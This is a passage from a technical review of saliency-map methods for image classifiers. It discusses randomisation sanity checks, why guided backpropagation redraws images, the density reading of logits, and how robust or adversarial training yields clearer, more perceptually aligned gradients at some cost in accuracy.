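| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more scattered highlights |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Outline stayed, signs scrambled | Outline stayed, signs scrambled |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely changed | Changed somewhat, but still highlighted most of the digit |

SmoothGrad's maps also changed in both tests, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the map of a bird became a noisy edge drawing rather than pure noise.

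A method that fails the first test is useless for debugging a network, because its maps would look the same if the network were broken. Passing it shows only that the maps depend on the weights. A program that seeded a random number generator with the weights and printed the noise would pass both tests. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

### Edges without any training

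An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness, using no network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. An edge map outlines the objects in a photograph, so viewers can easily mistake it for an explanation of the label.

Even an exact gradient can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so all the pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge, some ReLUs switch off and the gradient changes.

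A saliency map can show edges even if nobody trained the filter to find them. For example, a filter might compute, at each pixel in a row, twice the right-hand neighbour minus the pixel itself. Each output passes through a ReLU, and the results are summed to give the score. If the brightness is 1 everywhere, every output is 1 and each pixel's gradient, away from the ends of the row, is 2 − 1 = 1. If the brightness instead drops from 1 to 0.2 partway along the row, the filter's output at the drop is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the ReLU there switches off. The gradient becomes 2 just before the drop and −1 just after it but stays 1 at the other pixels, so the map shows the edge.

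This map correctly describes how the network responds to small changes, so a map can look like an edge drawing and still be accurate. But a viewer can't tell from that resemblance whether the network has learned anything.

### Multiplying by the image

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients keep the outline for a simpler reason. Both multiply gradients by the image or by its difference from a baseline. With a black baseline, a map of a white seven on a black background can only highlight pixels in the seven, whatever the network. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the image by random numbers instead of the gradient, the image's structure still dominated the result, particularly for digits.

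In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already objected to an earlier version of the study. They blamed two choices in the analysis. One was to compare the maps by rank correlation over all pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and those pixels all score zero in both maps. With that many shared zeros, two maps whose remaining scores are positive but unrelated have an expected rank correlation of about 0.98.

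When only the pixels that weren't black were counted, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomised. Most of the remaining correlation came from multiplying by the image, since multiplying one image by two unrelated random vectors gave results with a correlation of 0.42.

The other choice was to ignore signs. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero. In their full study, Adebayo and colleagues also found that the signed correlations for the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost immediately on Inception v3.

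*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2021) tests Integrated Gradients without its multiplication by the input. On randomised Inception networks, removing the multiplication almost halved the maps' similarity to the original, and the maps looked random from the third randomisation step onwards. The paper recommends comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

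So Integrated Gradients depends on the weights, but the most recognisable part of its map comes from the image. A pixel that is black in both the image and the baseline can't explain any difference between the network's outputs for the two, so the outline isn't an error. But only the signs and sizes of the scores inside the outline carry information about the network, and many displays remove the signs. Displays also usually stretch the scores to full brightness. In the digit experiments, the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores approached zero as the network lost its ability to recognise the digit, yet the rescaled pictures stayed just as bright.

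### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation can reconstruct the image from the network's filters, even without multiplying the gradient by the image. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves this for a network with one convolutional layer and random weights.

Suppose a patch of the image has the pixel values (3, 1), and eight filters of equal length point in evenly spaced directions. Only filters that point roughly the same way as the patch give a positive output and stay active. Here there are four, (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7), (0, 1) and (0.7, −0.7). They add up to about (2.4, 1), which has nearly the same direction as the patch. With many random filters the match becomes very close:

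average of the active filters ∝ y / ‖y‖, where y is the patch

The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its weight in the output layer. For the plain gradient, these weights are as often negative as positive, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights, so all the remaining filters move the sum closer to the patch. Combining the patches approximately restores the image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

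When filters cover smaller patches of the image, fewer of them are needed to produce a clear picture. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, an untrained convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, even though the fully connected network received a smaller image.

Training makes the copy less complete. Trained filters do not respond to some patches, especially those without edges, so the background disappears and the outline of the object remains. The result looks more like an explanation, but it still hardly depends on the class. Across 10,000 photographs, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far less with guided backpropagation than with the plain gradient. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient's map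 changed drastically, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that most other methods that alter the backward pass also ignore the later layers. One of these methods is a common variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It passes the class score back through the layers in proportion to each unit's positive contributions, so at every layer it multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries.

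Such multiplications make different signals more and more alike. Suppose the signal for "cat" is (1, 0), the signal for "dog" is (0, 1), and each layer replaces (a, b) with (2a + b, a + 2b). After three layers the signals are (14, 13) and (13, 14), which would give almost identical maps. Sixt and colleagues got practically the same LRP map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They prove that the signals converge to a single direction under fairly general conditions. This doesn't happen with the plain gradient because it keeps negative weights.

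Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the reconstruction result to several of these methods, assuming only that the random filters are equally likely to point in any direction. They interpret the maps more favourably, as pictures of the information the network uses rather than as importance scores. This interpretation seems reasonable for showing which parts of the input reach a trained network's later layers, but it doesn't help explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

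### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that sanity-check results depend on the images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight it. A map of an untrained network may happen to highlight it too. If so, the similarity between the maps wouldn't show that the method ignores the weights.

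They therefore designed tasks with two objects per image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso with a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the object from the first group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object relevant to each trained network's task, and its maps for untrained networks looked different. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass by this standard.

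These results are compatible with the reconstruction theory. A network trained only to recognise drinks and fruit can learn filters that don't respond to baboons, and guided backpropagation then leaves the baboon out of its map. So its maps can depend on what the filters have learned without depending much on the class being explained. But most of the evidence is example maps judged by eye, and guided backpropagation did less well on BlockMNIST, where it highlighted both the digit and the empty block. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

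*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to ranking methods by how much their maps change. SSIM, a common measure of similarity, compares two pictures patch by patch and depends on whether they are bright and dark in the same places. Two independent pictures of random noise have almost no similarity, so a method that produced only noise would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep networks often resemble noise, which may explain part of the plain gradient's good score.

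They also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If one unit's activation is five times another's, random weights give the weaker unit the larger contribution only about 13% of the time. In a residual network, skip connections carry signals around a randomised layer, so the logits may barely change, in which case the map should barely change either.

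To support their argument, Binder and colleagues ran an occlusion test on 1,000 photographs, replacing the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation identified the regions that mattered to the prediction much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients did. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that pixels that score highly in these maps feed many active units, so removing them disrupts the prediction whatever the class. The two groups disagree about why the maps survive randomisation. When Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass in the higher layers from only the weakest tenth of the active units, they got nearly the same maps as from the strongest tenth, so strong activations can't be the whole reason.

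The argument about intact lower layers is convincing for partial randomisation, but it is no defence of a method whose maps survive when every layer is random. Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer, and the bird was still visible in the guided backpropagation map. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour does. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

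Researchers have since modified the test but still use it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, describes a version by Hedström and colleagues that averages results over noisy copies of the input, which makes the comparison less sensitive to noise in the maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticism but still uses rank correlation, which is also close to zero for independent noise. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among others. For SplitLRP, one of the methods it examines, maps from before and after the last three layers of a network were randomized had a rank correlation of about 1.00, which is extreme enough to be informative even if smaller differences between methods aren't.

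### What the architecture contributes

A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so even random filters respond to local patterns. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the randomisation study, conjectures that this is why many maps look alike before and after training. It cites an experiment in which a simple classifier using the features of an untrained convolutional network misclassified only about 2% of handwritten digits. Other research has used untrained architectures to remove noise from a photograph or fill in missing parts, with no training images beyond the photograph itself.

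An untrained network can therefore pass on a lot of image structure, but that structure need not appear in the plain gradient. Nie and colleagues prove that the gradient of their random convolutional network looks like Gaussian noise when the network has many filters. They also saw only noise in the gradient of an untrained 16-layer network. The filter in the row-of-pixels example could trace edges because it was the only filter. With hundreds of filters and random output weights, the edge patterns largely cancel.

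The architecture thus helps explain the pictures from guided backpropagation, and perhaps the faint edges that SmoothGrad retains. But plain gradients have more structure in trained networks than in untrained ones, so training must also contribute.

### Logits as a model of typical images

Srinivas and Fleuret propose that training adds a model of the images themselves. A classifier only has to estimate the probability of each class given an image, but its logits can also be read as describing how probable each image is. Define the joint probability density of an image x and a class k as

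p(x, k) = exp(Sₖ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total over all images and classes equal to one. Dividing p(x, k) by its sum over the classes gives the softmax probability of class k, so the definition agrees with every prediction of the classifier. Dividing it instead by the overall probability of the class, p(k), gives the density of images within class k:

log p(x | k) = Sₖ(x) − log Z − log p(k)

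The last two terms don't depend on the image, so they disappear from the gradient:

∇ log p(x | k) = ∇Sₖ(x)

On this reading, the gradient of the "dog" logit shows which changes would make the image more typical of dogs. The classifier contains an implicit density model, even though nobody trained it to model images.

A change that makes an image more typical of a class can make that class less probable. Suppose an image has one pixel x and the two logits are −(x − 1)²/2 and −(x + 1)²/2, which describe bell curves centred on 1 and −1. At x = 3, the gradient of the first logit is −2, because a lower value is more typical of the first class. Yet raising x makes the first class more probable, because the first logit exceeds the second by 2x. A classifier with the logits x and −x gives the same probabilities, but its first logit has a gradient of 1 everywhere. Adding the same term to every logit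 doesn't change the softmax output, so the predictions don't determine which density model a classifier contains.

The same reading affects deletion tests that measure the change in a logit. If v is the change that removes some pixels, then

exp(Sₖ(x + v) − Sₖ(x)) = p(x + v | k) / p(x | k)

so the test measures how much less typical the image has become under the density model. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

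### Improving and worsening the density model

If the density model gives gradients their structure, improving the model should improve the maps. To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, a technique that brings the gradient of the model's log-density closer to that of the real data by minimising

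average of ½‖∇Sₖ(x) − ∇ log q(x)‖²

where q is the true density of images in class k. Nobody knows q, but integration by parts removes it. With a single pixel, write s for the logit's derivative. Expanding the square gives the average of ½s² − s·(log q)′, plus a constant, and the middle term can be rewritten:

average of s·(log q)′ = ∫ s·q′ dx = −∫ s′·q dx = −(average of s′)

This leaves the average of ½s² + s′ over real images to minimise. With many pixels, s′ becomes the sum of the second derivatives. The average is therefore lower when the logits have a small gradient and curve downwards at real images, so that each image is near a peak. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated the curvature by adding noise to an image and measuring how the logit changed.

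Another version penalised the size of the gradient but left out the curvature term. A third was meant to damage the density model by rewarding upward curvature at real images, up to a limit.

To compare the density models, they started from random inputs, followed each network's gradient to raise the logit of a class, and asked a separately trained classifier to identify the resulting images. None looked realistic, but some were much easier to recognise than others:

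| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised as the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (baseline) | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Reverse objective | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The maps followed the same broad pattern. The networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty produced maps that looked clearer than the baseline's, and the network trained with the reverse objective produced the noisiest. Srinivas and Fleuret also set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average colour and measured the remaining accuracy. The score-matching and gradient-penalty networks again did best, and the reverse-objective network did worst. But the two better networks may simply have coped better with missing pixels.

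To rule this out, they used each of the four networks' maps to choose which pixels to remove, and tested every choice on the baseline network. The gradients of the two improved networks were better than the baseline's own gradients at identifying pixels the baseline did not need.

Here, a map computed from one network explained another network better than that network's own map did. One possible explanation is that all the networks respond to similar regions of a photograph, but the baseline's gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, while the smoother gradients show which regions matter for larger ones. In that case, the borrowed map is more faithful to the baseline's response to deletion. Another possibility, compatible with the first, is that the borrowed map mostly shows where the object is, which helps with any accurate classifier. A good score in such a test therefore doesn't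 establish that a map shows anything specific to the network being tested. If the baseline alone relied on a watermark, for example, a borrowed map would probably miss it.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about the density explanation. Both successful methods shrink the gradient as well as change the density model, and the simple gradient penalty produced more recognisable images than score matching, which targets the density directly. Smoothness may therefore account for much of the improvement. The baseline's density model was also poor, since it assigned higher probability to noisy images than to real photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary training may slightly penalise large gradients and so improve the density model by accident, but they leave open why this would happen. Their results are good evidence that training with these methods changes the maps, but weaker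 evidence that an accurate density model explains the structure in ordinary maps.

### What viewers accept

Viewers may also supply some of the meaning themselves. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, in which someone who sees a bird's edges highlighted takes this to confirm that the network recognised the bird by its shape. They think an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation. However, they used numerical measures of similarity to compare the maps and did not test whether people make this mistake.

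The risk of being misled is greatest in photographs with one large object in the middle, because almost any map that follows edges will fall on the object. Suppose 90% of faithful maps and 80% of unfaithful ones fall on it. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a map is faithful should be only 53% confident after seeing it fall on the object. A map that highlights something unexpected, such as a tube in a chest X-ray, can be more informative, provided that viewers don't dismiss it as a mistake.

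The user studies give only indirect support. In the tangent-space study, students preferred more structured maps but didn't know that the maps were explanations. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, maps did little to help people find defective networks, but this doesn't show that people found the maps persuasive. Neither result establishes how much people's trust in a map depends on whether it highlights the object.

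Sundararajan and Taly, who defended Integrated Gradients against the randomisation results, agree that researchers need to find out how viewers interpret the difference between maps of trained and random networks. Researchers could test this directly by showing people both kinds of map for the same photographs, without the predicted labels, and asking which came from a trained network. If people did no better than guessing with a particular method, they could not use the visual appeal of its maps to judge whether the network had learned anything.

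## Which networks have gradients that can be trusted more?

Networks trained to keep their predictions when an image changes slightly have smoother gradients, in which people can more easily recognise objects. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) noticed this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* when they compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks' gradients traced edges and other features of the object, while the ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise. The researchers had only rescaled and clipped the values for display.

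Adversarial training replaces the usual loss with the worst loss near each training image:

average over images of max loss(x + δ, y), for changes δ no larger than ε

For each image, adversarial training searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

The difference is even more visible when a photograph is changed step by step along the gradient. It becomes grainy with an ordinary network but starts to look like another class with a robust one. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, called such gradients perceptually aligned and found them in a different kind of robust classifier, which averages its predictions over many noisy copies of the image. Their pictures had recognisable features of the intended class but often lacked overall coherence,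 as when a solar dish came out as several overlapping dishes. With little noise, features were scattered across the picture. More noise produced a single object, but it also makes the classifier less accurate.

They followed the logit gradient averaged over 20 noisy copies of the input, which is SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad normally explains a blurred version of the classifier instead of the classifier itself. This is mostly not a problem here because the blurred classifier makes the predictions, although it averages probabilities, while SmoothGrad averages logit gradients.

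Kaur and colleagues did not settle the cause. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) had suggested that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the data manifold, and later work developed this idea.

### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues explain aligned gradients by comparing a network's responses to realistic and unrealistic noise. Let u be random noise added to an image x, and let u_off be its off-manifold part. They measure relative off-manifold robustness as

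average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

where f is one of the network's outputs. A low value means that off-manifold noise causes little of the total change in the output. They measure how well the gradient g aligns with the manifold as

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

where g_off is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the tangent space. A low value again means good alignment.

For very faint noise, the two ratios are equal. The change in the output is then approximately g·u. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction and the directions are independent, the cross terms in (g·u)² average zero, which leaves

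average of (g·u)² = σ²‖g‖²

Off-manifold noise affects the logit only through the off-manifold part of the gradient, so its average effect is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing this by σ²‖g‖², the average effect of noise in all directions, cancels σ². The ratio of noise effects therefore equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. For the logit 3x₁ − x₂ and data on the line x₂ = x₁, the gradient has a squared length of 10 and its off-manifold part, (2, −2), has a squared length of 8, so both ratios are 0.8. The logit x₁ + x₂ has the same values on the line, but both its ratios are 0.

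The equivalence is exact only in the limit as the noise approaches zero. For stronger noise, the manifold's curvature also matters, because a large step away from one part of a curved surface may land on another part. The theorem doesn't explain why robust training would produce a low ratio, since it only expresses the same property in two ways.

Bordt and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the tangent part of the gradient from 0.31 to 0.68 of its length on the artificial digits of MNIST32. The off-manifold share of the squared length therefore fell from about 90% to 54%. The adversarially trained network is about nine times as sensitive to a typical tangent direction as to a typical off-manifold one, compared with about three times for the standard network. Adversarial training also improved alignment on the other datasets they tested.

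### What an ideal classifier would highlight

Srinivas and colleagues also analyse the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows exactly how the images of each class are distributed and outputs the true class probabilities. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability for class k is

∇ log P(k | x) = ∇ log p(x | k) − Σⱼ P(j | x) · ∇ log p(x | j)

Suppose cats and dogs appear in front of the same rooms and gardens. At a background pixel, ∇ log p(x | k) then has the same value d for both classes. The probabilities P(j | x) add up to 1, so the average weighted by them is also d, and the classifier's gradient there is d − d = 0. The gradient can therefore be nonzero only in the part of the image that carries the label, which Srinivas and colleagues call the signal.

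The result assumes that a mask can separate the signal from a background that is independent of the label. Srinivas and colleagues concede that this often fails when there are many diverse classes, where backgrounds also carry information. They also assume the data is slightly noisy, because otherwise the densities don't exist off the manifold and the ideal classifier has no defined gradient there.

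Independence from the label doesn't guarantee a zero gradient, however. A suppressor variable is independent of the label on its own, but the best classifier uses it to cancel noise and so has a nonzero gradient for it. For the classifier's gradient to be zero on the background, the background must also be unrelated to the object within each class.

The proof also assumes that the gradients of the class densities are tangent to the data manifold, which can fail when the classes lie on separate surfaces. Suppose one class lies on the line x₂ = 1 and the other on x₂ = −1, both with Gaussian noise of small variance σ². The difference between the ideal logits is 2x₂/σ², so its gradient is perpendicular to both lines. The gradient correctly has no x₁ component, since x₁ carries no information about the class, but it points away from the lines and so isn't a realistic direction. The theorem therefore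 gives good reason to expect an ideal gradient to ignore an irrelevant background, but weaker reason to expect it to describe realistic changes.

### Why a uniform penalty acts mainly off the manifold

Common methods of robust training don't distinguish realistic from unrealistic changes, so it is surprising that they should affect the two differently. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which by Pythagoras' theorem splits into two parts:

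loss + λ‖g‖² = loss + λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²

The training images lie on the manifold, so the loss depends on how the output varies along it. Shrinking g_on makes the classes harder to tell apart, but g_off can shrink without increasing the loss.

A linear model makes this concrete. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, with an average square of 1, and the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ should output twice their common value. Training minimises

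(2 − w₁ − w₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

Without the penalty, the weights (3, −1) fit as well as (1, 1). With any positive penalty, the best solution has two equal weights of 2/(2 + λ), so the off-manifold part disappears. The on-manifold part shrinks gradually, with weights of 0.99 for λ = 0.02, 0.91 for λ = 0.2, and 0.5 for λ = 2, where the model gives half the correct output.

This is a proof for linear models on flat data. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous theory and rely on experiments.

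Robust training also leaves one part of the logit gradient undetermined, because the adversarial loss, like the ordinary one, is unaffected by any term shared by all the logits. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses an adversarially trained classifier to guide image generation, on the grounds that its gradients resist arbitrary manipulation. This is reasonable for the gradient of the loss, but not for the gradient of a single logit. Even with a robust network, it is therefore safer to explain a log-probability or a difference between logits, where the shared term cancels.

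### Too little, enough and too much

Srinivas and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with added noise and with adversarial examples, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers to estimate the tangent space, and measured how much the output changed when they altered images by a fixed amount on or off the manifold. To measure how recognisable the gradients were, they compared them with the output of a diffusion model. All the methods followed the same pattern:

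| Regime | Effect of off-manifold changes | Effect of on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Likeness to the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Larger than on-manifold | About as in ordinary training | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Smaller than on-manifold | Still about the same | Still fairly high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Small | Small | Falls steeply | Falls |

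The experiments support the idea that off-manifold sensitivity is easier to remove than on-manifold sensitivity. Accuracy fell steeply only when on-manifold sensitivity began to fall, as expected from the argument about the penalty.

In the middle regime, the gradient can still lie mostly outside the tangent space, because there are so many more off-manifold directions. With 128 tangent directions out of 3,072, for example, a network can be twice as sensitive to a small random tangent step as to an off-manifold step of the same length and still have only 15% of its gradient's squared length in the tangent space.

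The gradients of adversarially trained networks on ImageNet also became more like the diffusion model's as robustness increased. But when Srinivas and colleagues trained some networks to be excessively robust on a version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixel images, accuracy fell and the gradients became less like the diffusion model's.

They also placed the letter "A" above or below a handwritten digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. The letter was the same in every image, so it carried no information about the class. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. This evidence is more direct than a picture of the gradient because it comes from changing the input and measuring the output. It also agrees with the BlockMNIST result, where the gradients of robust networks highlighted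 the digit but not the uninformative block.

### Likeness to a generative model

The diffusion model in these comparisons estimates the score, the direction in which an image would become more probable. If D(x, σ) is the model's cleaned-up version of an image with noise level σ, the score is

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

Srinivas and colleagues used LPIPS to compare this picture with the classifier's gradient. LPIPS passes both pictures through another neural network and compares the activations they produce. It matches human judgements of similarity fairly well.

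They showed that the gradients of moderately robust classifiers resemble those of a diffusion model of images, but this doesn't establish that the gradients predict how the classifier responds to larger changes. The diffusion model's score doesn't depend on the classifier, so a method that displayed the score for every classifier would get a perfect result on this comparison.

The similarity in the main CIFAR-10 comparison also concerns only a part of the logits that can't affect a prediction. The diffusion model covered all classes together, so Srinivas and colleagues added up the logit gradients of all ten classes, which leaves only what the logits have in common. For example, the gradients of the logits 2a + 10b and −2a + 10b add up to (0, 20), although b has no effect on the probabilities. The team reports similar results from comparing the gradient of one class with a diffusion model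 for that class, but a single logit also includes the common part.

Robust training could plausibly make gradients more faithful by reducing curvature, because a gradient that varies slowly stays accurate over larger changes to the image. Measuring how much this helps in practice requires tests that change the image.

### Training for sparser maps

The kind of change that adversarial training uses also affects the form of the map. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, start from the first-order approximation, in which a change δ raises the loss by g·δ, where g is now the gradient of the loss. If every pixel may change by at most ε, the worst change moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

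max of g·δ = ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

If the loss has gradient g = (3, −1) and each input can change by at most ε = 0.1, the worst change is (0.1, −0.1), which raises the loss by about 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. Adversarial training with this limit therefore approximately penalises the sum of the absolute gradients, which makes the map sparse by pushing many small entries to zero. Limiting the change in each patch of the image tends to produce maps with connected regions. An "elastic net" version penalises both the absolute and the squared gradients, which should make the map more stable.

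Gong and colleagues trained networks on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. They measured DiffROAR, the extra accuracy that a new network gains from the pixels with the largest gradients compared with those with the smallest:

| Training | DiffROAR (percentage points) | Sparsity (out of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.8 | 46.5 | 89.0% |
| Absolute penalty, ε = 0.01 | 3.0 | 56.7 | 90.5% |
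| Absolute penalty, ε = 0.05 | 2.1 | 62.0 | 84.1% |
| Absolute penalty, ε = 0.10 | 2.0 | 65.5 | 78.9% |
| Best elastic net | 3.2 | 57.4 | 87.7% |

A mild penalty improved all three measures. A stronger one made the maps even sparser, but the highlighted pixels became less informative and accuracy fell by ten points. A sparse map is therefore weak evidence that the penalty was the right strength.

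In artificial images with known deciding features, 16% of the highlighted pixels belonged to these features after standard training, compared with about 31% after training with the absolute penalty. The share of the deciding pixels that were highlighted rose from 44% to 65%. Even with the penalty, more than two thirds of the highlighted pixels lay outside the deciding features.

Gong and colleagues also trained networks to make their gradient maps match more closely the maps of where experts had looked when identifying birds. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the two maps rose from 33% to 51%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. This method needs particular care because it trains the gradient to match where people look. A network can reduce the gradient at a background pixel by not using the background, or by responding only to larger changes there,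 and the map would look the same in both cases.

### Smoothing the network's feature maps

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) adds a small smoothing block to an adversarially trained network, after the first group of layers. The block blurs each feature map with a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps. It is meant to remove fast variation inside the network before it reaches the gradient.

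From each collection, they took 1,000 images that all three networks had classified correctly and tested the plain gradient on them. The deletion score measures how much the output falls when they replace the highest-scoring pixels with the noisy average of their neighbours, a replacement method that Rong and colleagues designed.

| Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
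| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Sparsity, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Instability relative to logits, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Deletion score, Fashion MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Deletion score, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Deletion score, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training alone barely changed the deletion score of the plain gradient, and smoothing gave a clear improvement only on ImageNette. For Integrated Gradients, adversarial training raised the score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but smoothing then left it the same or slightly lower. The deletion score doesn't subtract the effect of deleting random pixels, so it tends to be higher for networks whose output falls more when any pixels are deleted, which makes comparisons between networks less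 reliable.

Bhusal and colleagues found that when they added noise to an image, adversarially trained networks' maps changed less than standard networks' maps, but changed more relative to the change in the logits. Smoothing only partly reversed this relative increase for the plain gradient. The relative measure is hard to interpret because it divides the relative change in each pixel's score by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes the logits change less and brings many of the scores close to zero, and both effects can raise the ratio even if the visible map is steadier.

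They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from 1 to 5 on two questions. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.1 for standard training, 3.0 for adversarial training and 3.3 with smoothing. The average ratings for whether the map made them trust the classification were 2.0, 3.1 and 3.1, respectively. Even the best maps scored only slightly above the middle of the scale. The students placed more trust in networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate than the standard ones, so their ratings are a poor guide to a network's reliability.

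### The cost in accuracy and computing

Robust training takes more computation because each step has to search for a harmful change. A penalty on the gradient avoids the search. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) already used such a penalty, and found that the adversarial examples that fooled its networks often fooled people as well. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, applied one to a large modern classifier, a Swin Transformer trained on ImageNet:

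| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

The penalty gave more than 90% of the robustness of adversarial training against an attack that could change every pixel by up to 4/255, and took about 63% of the computing time. Gradients from both kinds of training looked similar and mostly followed the edges in the image.

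The penalty worked much better in networks with smooth activation functions than in ReLU networks, probably because it limits the gradient only at the training images. In a ReLU network, the gradient can be small at an image but jump at the nearest border between regions. Gong and colleagues got unstructured maps when they added a penalty directly to the loss, so the method evidently doesn't work in every setting.

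The accuracy lost to adversarial training varies a lot. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks against changes of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%, 91.4%, 89.2% and 86.3% respectively. Bhusal and colleagues' networks lost 25 points on ImageNette, much more than the 7 points lost on the full ImageNet, even though their training allowed smaller changes. They used a smaller network trained from scratch, which may explain part of the difference.

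Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for an artificial task in which one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. For example, 10,000 weak features might each have an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who moves each weak feature by 0.06 can shift its average to 0.03 in the wrong direction. Under this attack, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered inputs is right at most 19% of the time, however much data it was trained on.

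### A retrained network is a different network

In that task, the accurate classifier's gradient is spread evenly over 10,000 weak features, while the robust classifier's gradient singles out the strong one. The robust classifier's map is easier to read and correct for that classifier. It would be completely wrong as an explanation of the accurate classifier, which doesn't use the strong feature.

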